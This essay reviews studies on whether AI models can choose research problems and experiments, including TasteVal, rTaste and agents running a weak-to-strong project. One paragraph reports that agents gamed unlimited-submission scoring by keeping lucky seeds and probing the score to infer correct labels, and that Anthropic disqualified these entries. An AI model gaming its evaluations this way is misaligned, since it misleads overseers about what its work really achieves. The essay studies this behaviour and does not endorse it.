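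The papers also had an advantage, because researchers had already done the work and could have dropped any project that failed. This may be why reviewers expected the researchers' ideas to work better here, but expected the AI ideas to work better in the 2024 study, where the human ideas were ordinary ones that nobody had tried yet. Reviewers here also correctly labelled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews, so any prejudice against AI ideas could have affected the scores.

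Matching was a poor guide to quality across the six models. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest, matched the most ideas but got the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but got the highest rating of the six, 46.9, and beat the published papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. In machine learning systems, with no topic assigned, Llama scored 4.3% for matching ideas and DeepSeek scored 0.9%. Llama may have matched more because it wrote vaguer proposals, which are easier to match.

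### Better designs for political science

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) directly compared research questions and study designs in political economy. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and together the models produced over 260 usable proposals. Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field and Hall's former adviser, as examples of good taste.

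Graders then compared each AI proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics, chosen because they didn't know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own research question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach us more about an important question or mechanism if nobody knew the answer yet.

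Models released before 2026 nearly always lost on design. GPT-4 won only 9% of its comparisons. Early models tended to suggest comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which is a weak design because the two groups usually differ in other ways too. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's published designs. They look for natural experiments, in which some accident or rule exposes similar people or places to different conditions. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of its comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the results.

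The models did much worse on the value of their questions. According to 杨, no model from before 2026 won more than half of these comparisons, and no OpenAI model has done so since. Astra 6.1 and 6.2 did worse than some cheaper models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's papers. With 19 models in the test, that result could be luck, especially as the newer Fable 5.2 didn't repeat it.

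Snyder's questions may have had an advantage. His papers are highly cited partly because other scholars decided that the questions mattered, and the models had to find different ones. The two results could also be connected, because a model aiming for a rigorous design may settle for a small question that a natural experiment can easily answer. For instance, a rule that changes at a certain town size allows a clean comparison of towns just above and below that size, but the rule itself may hardly matter. Economists and political scientists are tempted to make the same trade-off. If models made it more often as they got better at design, that would explain how Astra 6.2 could do so well on one measure and so badly on the other.

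The doctoral candidates did not agree consistently about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful target in a field like political science, or that people may value a question partly because a person came up with it. But if graders had no shared standard at all, each model should have won about half of its comparisons on average. The models kept losing, so at least some graders, perhaps the AI ones, consistently preferred Snyder's questions. A standard that only AI graders share would be weak evidence about what political scientists ought to study.

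### Plans for physics projects

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested research planning separately from the choice of question. They started with eight projects that experts had thought up without AI, on topics ranging from gravitational waves to the laser treatment of telescope parts. For each project, a student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

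Four senior physicists scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was unusually thin. The AI plans scored lowest on feasibility and timing, averaging 3.24. Reviewers complained of round-number timelines and irrelevant methods.

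Two AI reviewers gave the human plans about the same scores as the physicists did, but scored the AI plans almost a full point higher. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues found no sign that a model preferred plans from its own company, so the AI reviewers seem to favor the style that AI systems share. This makes it hard to trust studies that use only AI judges to compare AI ideas with human ones.

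This preference probably doesn't explain the main pattern in political economy. Human graders there also favoured the newest models' designs, and a general preference for AI writing should have helped the models' questions as much as their designs.

The physics plans were short, with at most 300 words on method, and nobody carried them out. Even so, models from 2025 could plan a project about as well as a junior researcher in the field when an expert supplied the question.

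### What to study and how to study it

The two studies from November 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a field works on but not the approaches it takes. In the other study, on political economy, the newest models came up with excellent approaches but mostly unimpressive questions.

Some of the conflict arises because the researchers mean different things by a problem. In IdeaTaste, an agent matches a paper's problem if it notices, for example, that fetching experts slows a model down. Anyone who reads the field knows this, so noticing it takes knowledge more than judgment. The graders in political economy had to decide whether the answer to a question would teach them much, which is closer to what Hamming meant by choosing an important problem.

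Approaches also differ between the fields. In machine learning, the approach is often the invention itself, and many mechanisms could address the same problem. In political economy, a good design often applies a familiar kind of natural experiment to a new case, and a model can learn those kinds from published papers. Model strength matters too. Models before 2026 also did badly at designing political studies, so the inexpensive models in IdeaTaste may simply be less capable than newer ones.

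Zhong and colleagues' own data also cast doubt on the claim that models are good at finding directions. In two of their four set-ups, they assigned topics to the agents in proportion to how common those topics were in the literature. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents working on automated research covered 192 different tasks when they were assigned topics and could see each other's earlier proposals, nearly as many as the 200 in the researchers' papers. They covered only 36 when they chose freely, and 39 when they were also given a list of the field's most common tasks and methods. So the agents covered the field broadly mainly when they were assigned topics.

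Both studies therefore suggest that problem choice is a weakness. When models choose their own problems, small ones concentrate on a few topics, and most leading ones produce questions that graders find less valuable than a top scholar's. The concentration is a problem even if one rejects the graders' standards, because a hundred agents working on the same topic explore little more than one. It may also be the easier fault to correct, since a person or a simple program can assign the agents to different topics. That would still leave the problem of choosing which of the resulting questions deserves a year of work.

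Scientists who use AI already divide the work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They may do this out of habit or enjoyment as much as because of any weakness in the models.

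For approaches, the evidence favours the absorption view, at least on paper. The models that overtook Snyder's designs were off the shelf. The older models that lost also had summaries of his papers, so the summaries can't explain the improvement. It probably came from the newer models' training, but how much came from pretraining isn't public. The models' questions have not improved as much. Perhaps papers teach methods more clearly than importance, because an author has to explain a design in detail but can defend a question in a paragraph. Or perhaps there is no settled standard for a model to absorb, if even doctoral candidates in the field can't agree on which questions are better.

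Nobody has carried out the AI proposals in political economy, so the designs still need testing. A proposed natural experiment may depend on records that don't exist, or on a rule that officials ignored. Snyder's designs, by contrast, had already worked with real data. The prompting ideas from 2024 also impressed expert reviewers at first, but they seemed less impressive after researchers had spent a hundred hours on each one.

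## How well do models choose experiments when they can see results?

The researchers who carried out the AI-written prompting ideas had to keep each idea's core method, even if the early results were poor. Normally a researcher would change course after a disappointing week. Much of experimental taste lies in such changes, and a model can only show that taste if it sees the results of its experiments and chooses the next one itself.

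### A researcher who doesn't write code

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn give a model this freedom, but a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs and runs the experiments the model describes. A model therefore can't do well just by being a good programmer. The coding agent reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

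The test has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in training text, but they published one they had decided not to use. In that task, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The pages include menus, spam and machine translations, and there is over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu. A small model trains on the selection and is scored on how well it predicts good text in the nine languages, which count equally. The researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the pages and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text.

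Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, and must finish within 120 hours overall. After each experiment, the researcher sees a score on a validation set. The final result comes from a similar test set that stays hidden.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to the tasks, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review. They then worked with the same budgets and coding agent as the models, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The expert baseline for each task was the best attempt from about three experts.

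### Counting taste in hours

A model's compute multiplier on a task is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a certain score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. The score used is the expert's final score, or the model's final score if the model never catches up with her. If she reaches her final score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never catches up, and takes 40 hours to reach a final score that she reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so 4 on one task and 0.25 on another give √(4 × 0.25) = 1.

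This measure gives a model no credit for how far it exceeds the expert's best score. To reduce the problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then multiply the result by Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts. A model 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 would get a multiplier of 1.8 if Opus 5.0 were 1.2 times as efficient as the experts. The conversion assumes that Opus 5.0 has the same advantage over the experts at every score, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

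The table also gives each model's final score, on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
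| Best expert per task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 needs roughly 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert does in 40. The multiplier's interval is wide, mainly because results differ so much between tasks, but it is the only one in the table that lies entirely above 1. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary. These results are from October 2026 and don't cover newer models such as Fable 5.2.

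Dividing the work between two agents doesn't seem to have held the models back. When Opus 4.8 wrote and ran its own code, its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it got when directing the coding agent. Cheating doesn't explain the best scores. An AI auditor checked every run for it and flagged none of the final submissions from the four top models.

### Two speeds of progress

The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0) since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores show no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

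The two trends are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose each doubling of computing adds 0.15 to the score on some task. A model that is always 0.15 ahead of the expert will reach her final score in half the time, so a final result only 15% better gives it a multiplier of 2. In the table, the multiplier does double for roughly every 0.15 added to the final score. If scores double every 14.6 months, the time needed to add 0.15 is

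from 0.30 to 0.45: 14.6 × log₂(0.45/0.30) ≈ 8.5 months

from 1.00 to 1.15: 14.6 × log₂(1.15/1.00) ≈ 2.9 months

Steady growth in scores could therefore produce much of the sharp acceleration in the multiplier, without any sudden change in how the models do research. The multiplier is still the more useful number for a laboratory short of computing, because it measures how much computing better choices save. For someone who wants the best result from a fixed budget, the models' lead over the experts is modest.

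### Telling an effect from noise

The transcripts show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real, a weakness that is mostly not visible in the scores. In the best human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert used the first experiment to measure how much the score varied when nothing had changed, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

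If repeated runs of one experiment have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of σ√2. A change that does nothing will then look like an improvement half the time, and like an improvement of at least σ about 24% of the time. Running each version four times and averaging reduces the 24% to about 8%, but takes four times as much computing. Part of experimental taste is knowing when the repeats are worth the extra computing. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to have little noise in the scoring, so the models' weakness may do more damage in noisier experiments.

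Textbooks explain why experiments need repeating, so a model has surely read about it. When a model doesn't repeat its experiments, it seems more likely that it isn't using what it has read than that the literature leaves it out.

The experts also worked in smaller steps. They proposed about 49 experiments per run, usually with one change in each, and cancelled about five. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and cancelled one or two. Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped an idea halfway unless there was a bug. Older models, such as OpenAI's o1, had a more basic problem. Once they had a working solution, they mostly just tried different settings for it.

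More reasoning between experiments helps. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 with little reasoning, 0.97 with a medium amount and 1.29 with the maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also built a version that had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary version with maximum reasoning, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no gain. This version often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop, and it searched the literature more widely. All these versions had the same weights, so a good part of the taste that TasteVal measures depends on how much a model thinks about what it already knows.

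### Working without a score

Researchers seldom get a reliable score within minutes of each experiment, and they often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the researcher had no validation set and knew that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it.

Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models lost a little over half their efficiency, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts attempted only the normal version, so the new figures understate how well the models would compare with people who also had no score.

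Both models nearly always responded by building their own test. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 usually held out part of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the hidden scores poorly. Choosing a good substitute for an unknown goal is closer to problem choice than anything else in TasteVal is, because the researcher has to work out what matters before she can measure it.

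### Predicting the next score

A researcher who could predict every result would never have to run an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on 1,173 experiments from earlier runs on four of the tasks. Each model read the task, the description of an experiment and the scores of the experiments before it in the same run, then predicted the next score. The error measure adjusts for how much scores had been moving:

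error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between successive scores so far

If the earlier scores were 60, 64 and 62, the changes were 4 and 2, so the average change is 3. A prediction that misses by 1.5 then has an error of 0.5.

Using the last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.61, and using the best score so far gives 0.56. Randomness in training and scoring makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. They have improved by only about 0.05 a year, and at that pace they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

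No experts made these predictions, so we don't know whether people would do better. But the models' errors are large, even though the best models now make better use of computing than the experts do. When experiments are cheap and scores come quickly, a researcher can make up for poor foresight by testing more. Forecasts from papers alone, such as those from Mule and colleagues' fine-tuned model, matter more when each test takes months.

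### No inventions

To find out how original the solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. A submission counted as tuned if it followed an existing recipe, composed if it combined published components, modified if it changed the structure of at least one of them, and invented if some component was entirely new. None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the models' most efficient runs.

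None of the experts invented anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Among the models, runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 mostly ended in composed solutions, and less efficient runs mostly ended in tuned ones. Doing well therefore depended largely on knowing the published components, which wide reading provides, and on finding out through experiments which of them worked together.

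Forty hours of computing may be too little for an invention to improve results. In that case, TasteVal can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that because models have so far improved by getting better at tuning and adapting existing ideas, progress could slow if further gains require new ones.

### Choosing before any results

In rTaste, Kanke asked agents to choose follow-up experiments without feedback. The agents read seven papers from August and September 2026. Each of six models worked on every paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a small team, and could consult the paper's code and search the literature. Each time, the model proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then tried to run all the experiments, including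 the ones ranked last, which ordinary research would have left untested.

Three AI auditors looked at the results, and two other AI judges searched for earlier work. They rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, though "new" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet, because the papers were only weeks old. In a second round, AI reviewers judged that 73 of the 194 also built on the paper or opened a new direction, and that few or none of ten researchers would come up with each one.

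Most proposals were more predictable. About two-thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. When the models read only the paper and listed ten follow-up experiments, their lists included 44% of the proposals. For one paper about generating text faster, all eight agents and teams from the four larger models put the same check first.

In 38% of cases, the agents' first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But this was only 3 percentage points better than always picking the experiment the agent had written first, with an interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank the five in roughly that order.

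The first choices also passed their thresholds more often than the last choices, 47% of the time compared with 29%. This may not be a mistake, because an experiment with a 47% chance of passing provides slightly more information on average than one with a 29% chance, about 1.00 bits compared with 0.87. But these percentages are averages over many experiments, and some individual chances must have been much higher or lower.

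The poor rankings may not mean that the models choose experiments badly. The auditors knew the results and gave higher ranks to sound experiments that had passed, mostly because these provided clearer evidence, so no ranking made in advance could have fully matched their verdicts. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models in the study. Nobody asked people to do the same task, so 38% might be normal for a good researcher. The agents may also have put less reasoning into the ranking because every experiment was going to run anyway.

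A model that uses a fixed budget well apparently does not always propose the least obvious experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about two-thirds of all the proposals that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. Of Astra's 70 proposals, 42 met both criteria, compared with 10 of 65 from Opus 5.5, the best model on TasteVal. However, the AI reviewers recommended a larger study more often after experiments by Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

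### The next step in real research

*When AI builds itself* compares next steps suggested by Claude models with those taken by Anthropic researchers. Anthropic used sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Each model saw only what had happened before the detour and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's step was better.

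Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%. The 13-point improvement is about two standard errors if the results are treated as independent, so it is probably real. But Anthropic points out that the comparisons used moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the figures don't show that a model has better judgment than the researchers.

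An invented example shows how strongly this selection can affect the result. Suppose a person and a model are equally good, and each independently picks a good step half the time. When both steps are good or both are bad, the judge chooses at random. At moments where the person picked a bad step, the model wins

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

of the comparisons. At moments where the person picked a good step, it wins only 25%. An equally good model would therefore look much better than the person in the first set and much worse in the second.

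Anthropic also tested a second set of 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge, itself a Claude model, wasn't simply favouring suggestions from other Claude models, since it would then have chosen them more often. Together, the two sets give no sign that the models choose better than the researchers do. They do suggest that a model could often give a useful second opinion when a researcher is about to go wrong, if she could recognise those moments in time.

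Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to estimate where they would have led. The judge had much better evidence about the researcher's own step, because it had access to what happened next.

### Nine agents on one problem

In April 2026, agents went further than suggesting steps and ran a whole project. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. People may face the same problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

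(method's score − weak model's score) / (ideal score − weak model's score)

The ideal score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the ideal score is 80% and a method scores 75%, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points in the gap, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. The agents tested their own ideas, shared their findings on a forum and reached 0.97 after five more days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The agents succeeded in some directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so the researchers' taste was wrong in those cases.

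But people had already made the most important choices. They picked the problem, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says was partly because it has a single objective measure of success. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. DeepSeek's agents in IdeaTaste similarly narrowed their topics when they chose freely.

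The agents also exploited the scoring, which allowed unlimited submissions. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but they show that searching hard for a high score can lead agents away from the question the score was meant to measure.

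The legitimate methods only partly carried over to other settings. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the models and data the agents worked with.

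### Taste or volume

Wen, Qiu and colleagues question whether such agents need taste at all, or just a wide variety of ideas. If each idea has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When experiments take few resources, an agent can make up for weaker judgment by running more of them. A researcher with good taste whose ideas each have a 20% chance of success has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. An agent whose ideas each have a 5% chance of success has a 23% chance with five attempts, but a 92% chance with fifty.

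Trying many ideas can substitute for taste only if the ideas differ and quick tests can reliably identify the ones that work. The agents needed help coming up with different ideas, and they gamed the tests. Training a model took less than two hours in the weak-to-strong study, but nobody can try fifty research programmes that take a year each, so choosing problems still requires taste.

The agents ran many experiments, but they also used what they learned from them. During development, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried having Claude write a large collection of specific ideas in advance, and progress was much slower. Many ideas that had sounded sensible didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Agents also did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps. When they organised the work themselves, they often tested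 an idea's main assumption with an experiment that needed little computing before running the full version. These trials were informal, but they are the most direct evidence here that seeing results improves a model's choices beyond what it can plan from reading.

In a later study by Anthropic, Claude did much better on average with feedback than human researchers did without it, but the comparison also reflects differences in effort and ability. Claude searched for ways to reduce deception in a small model and tested its methods as it went, with more than 150 attempts in one run. On average, its best methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score. Six experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their proposals, closed 20% on average. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic treats the comparison as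 evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

Most of Claude's methods in that study came from the literature. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of its proposals used the same published technique, which it then improved over many rounds. As in TasteVal, the model started from what it had read and used results to make adjustments.

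### Why the results differ

The models do best when someone else has chosen the problem and supplied a quick, reliable score. Under those conditions, the best of them use computing power more efficiently than experts, and a group of them can outdo two researchers within days. Their advantage shrinks when they must build their own measure of progress. The evidence is weaker still when they choose among their own questions, as in rTaste, or have to match a researcher who is already pursuing a good approach.

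The studies differ in how they score models as well as in their tasks, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. TasteVal uses measured scores, while rTaste and Anthropic's comparison of next steps rely on AI judges. The agents in rTaste also saw no results before they ranked their proposals. Their poor rankings could therefore reflect weak problem choice, a lack of feedback or noisy judges. Kanke proposes an experiment that would help separate these explanations, in which an agent spends a fixed budget on its own proposals and can change its plans after the first results. Giving researchers the same budget would provide the missing human comparison.

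It is now hard to argue that experimental taste can be learned only from experience. Off-the-shelf models matched or beat people who had years of research experience and had just read up on the subject. The models had up to 40 hours of results to learn from, as did the experts.

A weaker form of the experience view may still be true, because the models may have had relevant practice before their release. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train models on programming and other tasks with checkable results, but they publish few details. If that training included many small machine learning experiments, a model's skill could come from running them as well as from reading papers. Jaffe and Sherburn think that companies may not yet be training for experimental taste directly and that it may be improving as a by-product of general ability. TasteVal can't show where the skill came from,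 because it only measures how well a finished model chooses experiments.

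## Must an AI researcher gather its own experience over years?

Reading isn't enough if part of research taste comes only from seeing how choices turn out. A scientist sees this over a career, so her experience is long, first-hand and continuous. A model could have experience with only some of these properties. For example, it might study another researcher's results, practise on thousands of short projects in parallel, or rely on notes instead of memories.

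David Silver and Richard Sutton, pioneers of reinforcement learning, make the best-known case for experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that learning mostly from human data holds AI back, and that the next large gains will come from agents that learn from their own actions. These agents would learn from long streams of experience instead of the short conversations today's models have. They would act directly on the world and could reason in non-human terms. Their rewards would come from what happens in the world rather than from "human prejudgement".

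The change in rewards matters most for taste. A judge trained on citations or referees' opinions learns what people already consider good, while a model rewarded for results can discover that an unpopular idea works. In the weak-to-strong study, for instance, Claude agents succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. But a two-hour training run also produces a real result, so a model might need to learn from results without needing years of them.

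### Keeping past results in view

The simplest substitute for years of experience is to show the model what has happened so far, without changing its weights. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on two problems in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. One was to improve a standard method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy. The other was to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard, which was initially 35.9 minutes.

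In each round, a model wrote 50 or 80 ideas in ordinary language, then turned them into programs that ran in parallel. For some of the next round's ideas, it saw earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and had to write variants that combined their strengths. For the rest, it saw a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different.

Within ten rounds, the best accuracy reached 69.4% and the best training time fell to 19.7 minutes. Having more attempts doesn't explain these improvements. When GPT-5 wrote the same number of ideas for the second problem without seeing any results, it did about as well at first but clearly worse after one round.

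The search did slightly better than the best student in a Stanford course with the same mathematics assignment, who had reached 68.8%. On the other problem, it fell far behind the best human entry on a public leaderboard, which took under 2.1 minutes. Two of the three models stopped improving early, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on.

A model keeps what it learns this way only as long as it has the text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compares teaching a model like this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He found that models picked up his preferences while helping him write an essay, then lost them when the session ended. Summaries preserved only part of what the models had learned. A coding agent would sometimes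 undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because the summary left out the reason for it.

This should be less of a problem for research done on computers than for learning the saxophone, since most of the results are already text or numbers. Patel makes a similar exception for software. Notes can hold much of what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, if the agent notices what matters and writes down why it matters.

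### Other researchers' logs

Fine-tuning a model on the logs of finished projects stores the lessons in its weights, so it keeps them from one session to the next. The model doesn't need to have done the projects itself. When Mule and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the results of other people's ideas, it became much better at predicting which new ideas would win. But it lost its lead over GPT-5 outside language processing, so a model may need logs from each field it works in.

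A log also records only the results of the choices its author made. A careful researcher seldom trusts a single run, so her logs contain few examples of doing so and discovering the mistake a week later. A model that makes this mistake can learn little from them about how to recover. Logs of agents' work can cover more of the bad choices. Kanke has released the forecasts and outcomes for all 415 proposed experiments, including those the agents ranked last, and Si and colleagues have released the records of their executed ideas. Both collections are too new for anyone to know how much taste a model can learn from them.

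### Practice on many short projects

Reinforcement learning is closer to first-hand experience, because a model's own choices produce the results that change its weights. Si and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-30B, an open model. In each round, the model proposed 256 ideas for the mathematics task. Each idea's reward was the accuracy it reached, or zero if the program failed. Over 40 rounds, the model saw the outcomes of about 10,000 ideas. A scientist who runs one small experiment a week would see about a tenth as many in 20 years.

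The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round didn't improve. On the other task, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round used one of two simple changes at the start, and 119 did by round 68. The model also reasoned less before answering. Ideas from long reasoning more often failed to run, and Si and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to keep its ideas simple. Some of the rise in average reward may therefore reflect fewer failed programs rather than better ideas.

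An invented example shows why training can have this effect. Suppose a safe idea always reaches 50% accuracy, while a bold one reaches 70% one time in ten and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.50 for the safe idea and 0.07 for the bold one, so training favours the safe idea. But if a laboratory tries 128 bold ideas that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them reaches 70% is

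1 − 0.9¹²⁸ ≈ 0.999999

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model's average idea, but a laboratory needs only its best idea to be good. Si and colleagues tried showing their model its earlier attempts, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalising similar ideas. They stopped after seeing no clear gains in the first rounds. They trained only one medium-sized model, on one problem at a time, so practice on many different problems might work better.

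The loss of variety extends beyond research ideas. In a panel discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that models trained by reinforcement learning keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories, according to 张's Chinese news report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*.

### Learning on the job

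In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, companies are wasting effort by drilling them on skills such as using a spreadsheet, and that otherwise AI that can do everything a person can isn't close.

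The members of Patel's panel explained why continual learning is hard. As 张 reports, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that a model fine-tuned in hundreds of small steps starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less and preserves these abilities better, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, another AI company, added that a model trained repeatedly from the same base eventually stops improving, so companies train a new base.

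Frequent retraining may be a good enough substitute for continuous learning. O'Neill described Cursor's coding model, Composer, whose developers test a new version every five hours and release it if it has improved. If a company trains each new model on the logs of the previous one, the new model starts with the previous one's experience.

Copies of a model could also pool what they learn, which Patel considers a major advantage over people. If a thousand copies each finished one four-month project, together they would have 1,000 outcomes in four months. A scientist who finishes three projects a year would need more than 300 years to collect that many. With 1,000 outcomes, the copies could easily distinguish a kind of project that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time.

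But more copies don't make any one result arrive sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster of computers only allows more experiments per round. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, which she wrote with Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes his related argument that developers of products such as self-driving cars have to wait for failures in the real world, and that people may not want to be the test subjects.

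An AI researcher therefore doesn't need a long career to see many outcomes, but it does have to wait for slow ones. If it takes ten years to learn whether a question was worth pursuing, running a thousand copies of the researcher won't shorten the wait. The literature has an advantage over new experience here, because it covers questions that were first asked more than ten years ago.

### Mathematics

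In mathematics, a model hardly has to wait to find out whether an argument works. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step, so when one argument fails, the model can try another without a laboratory.

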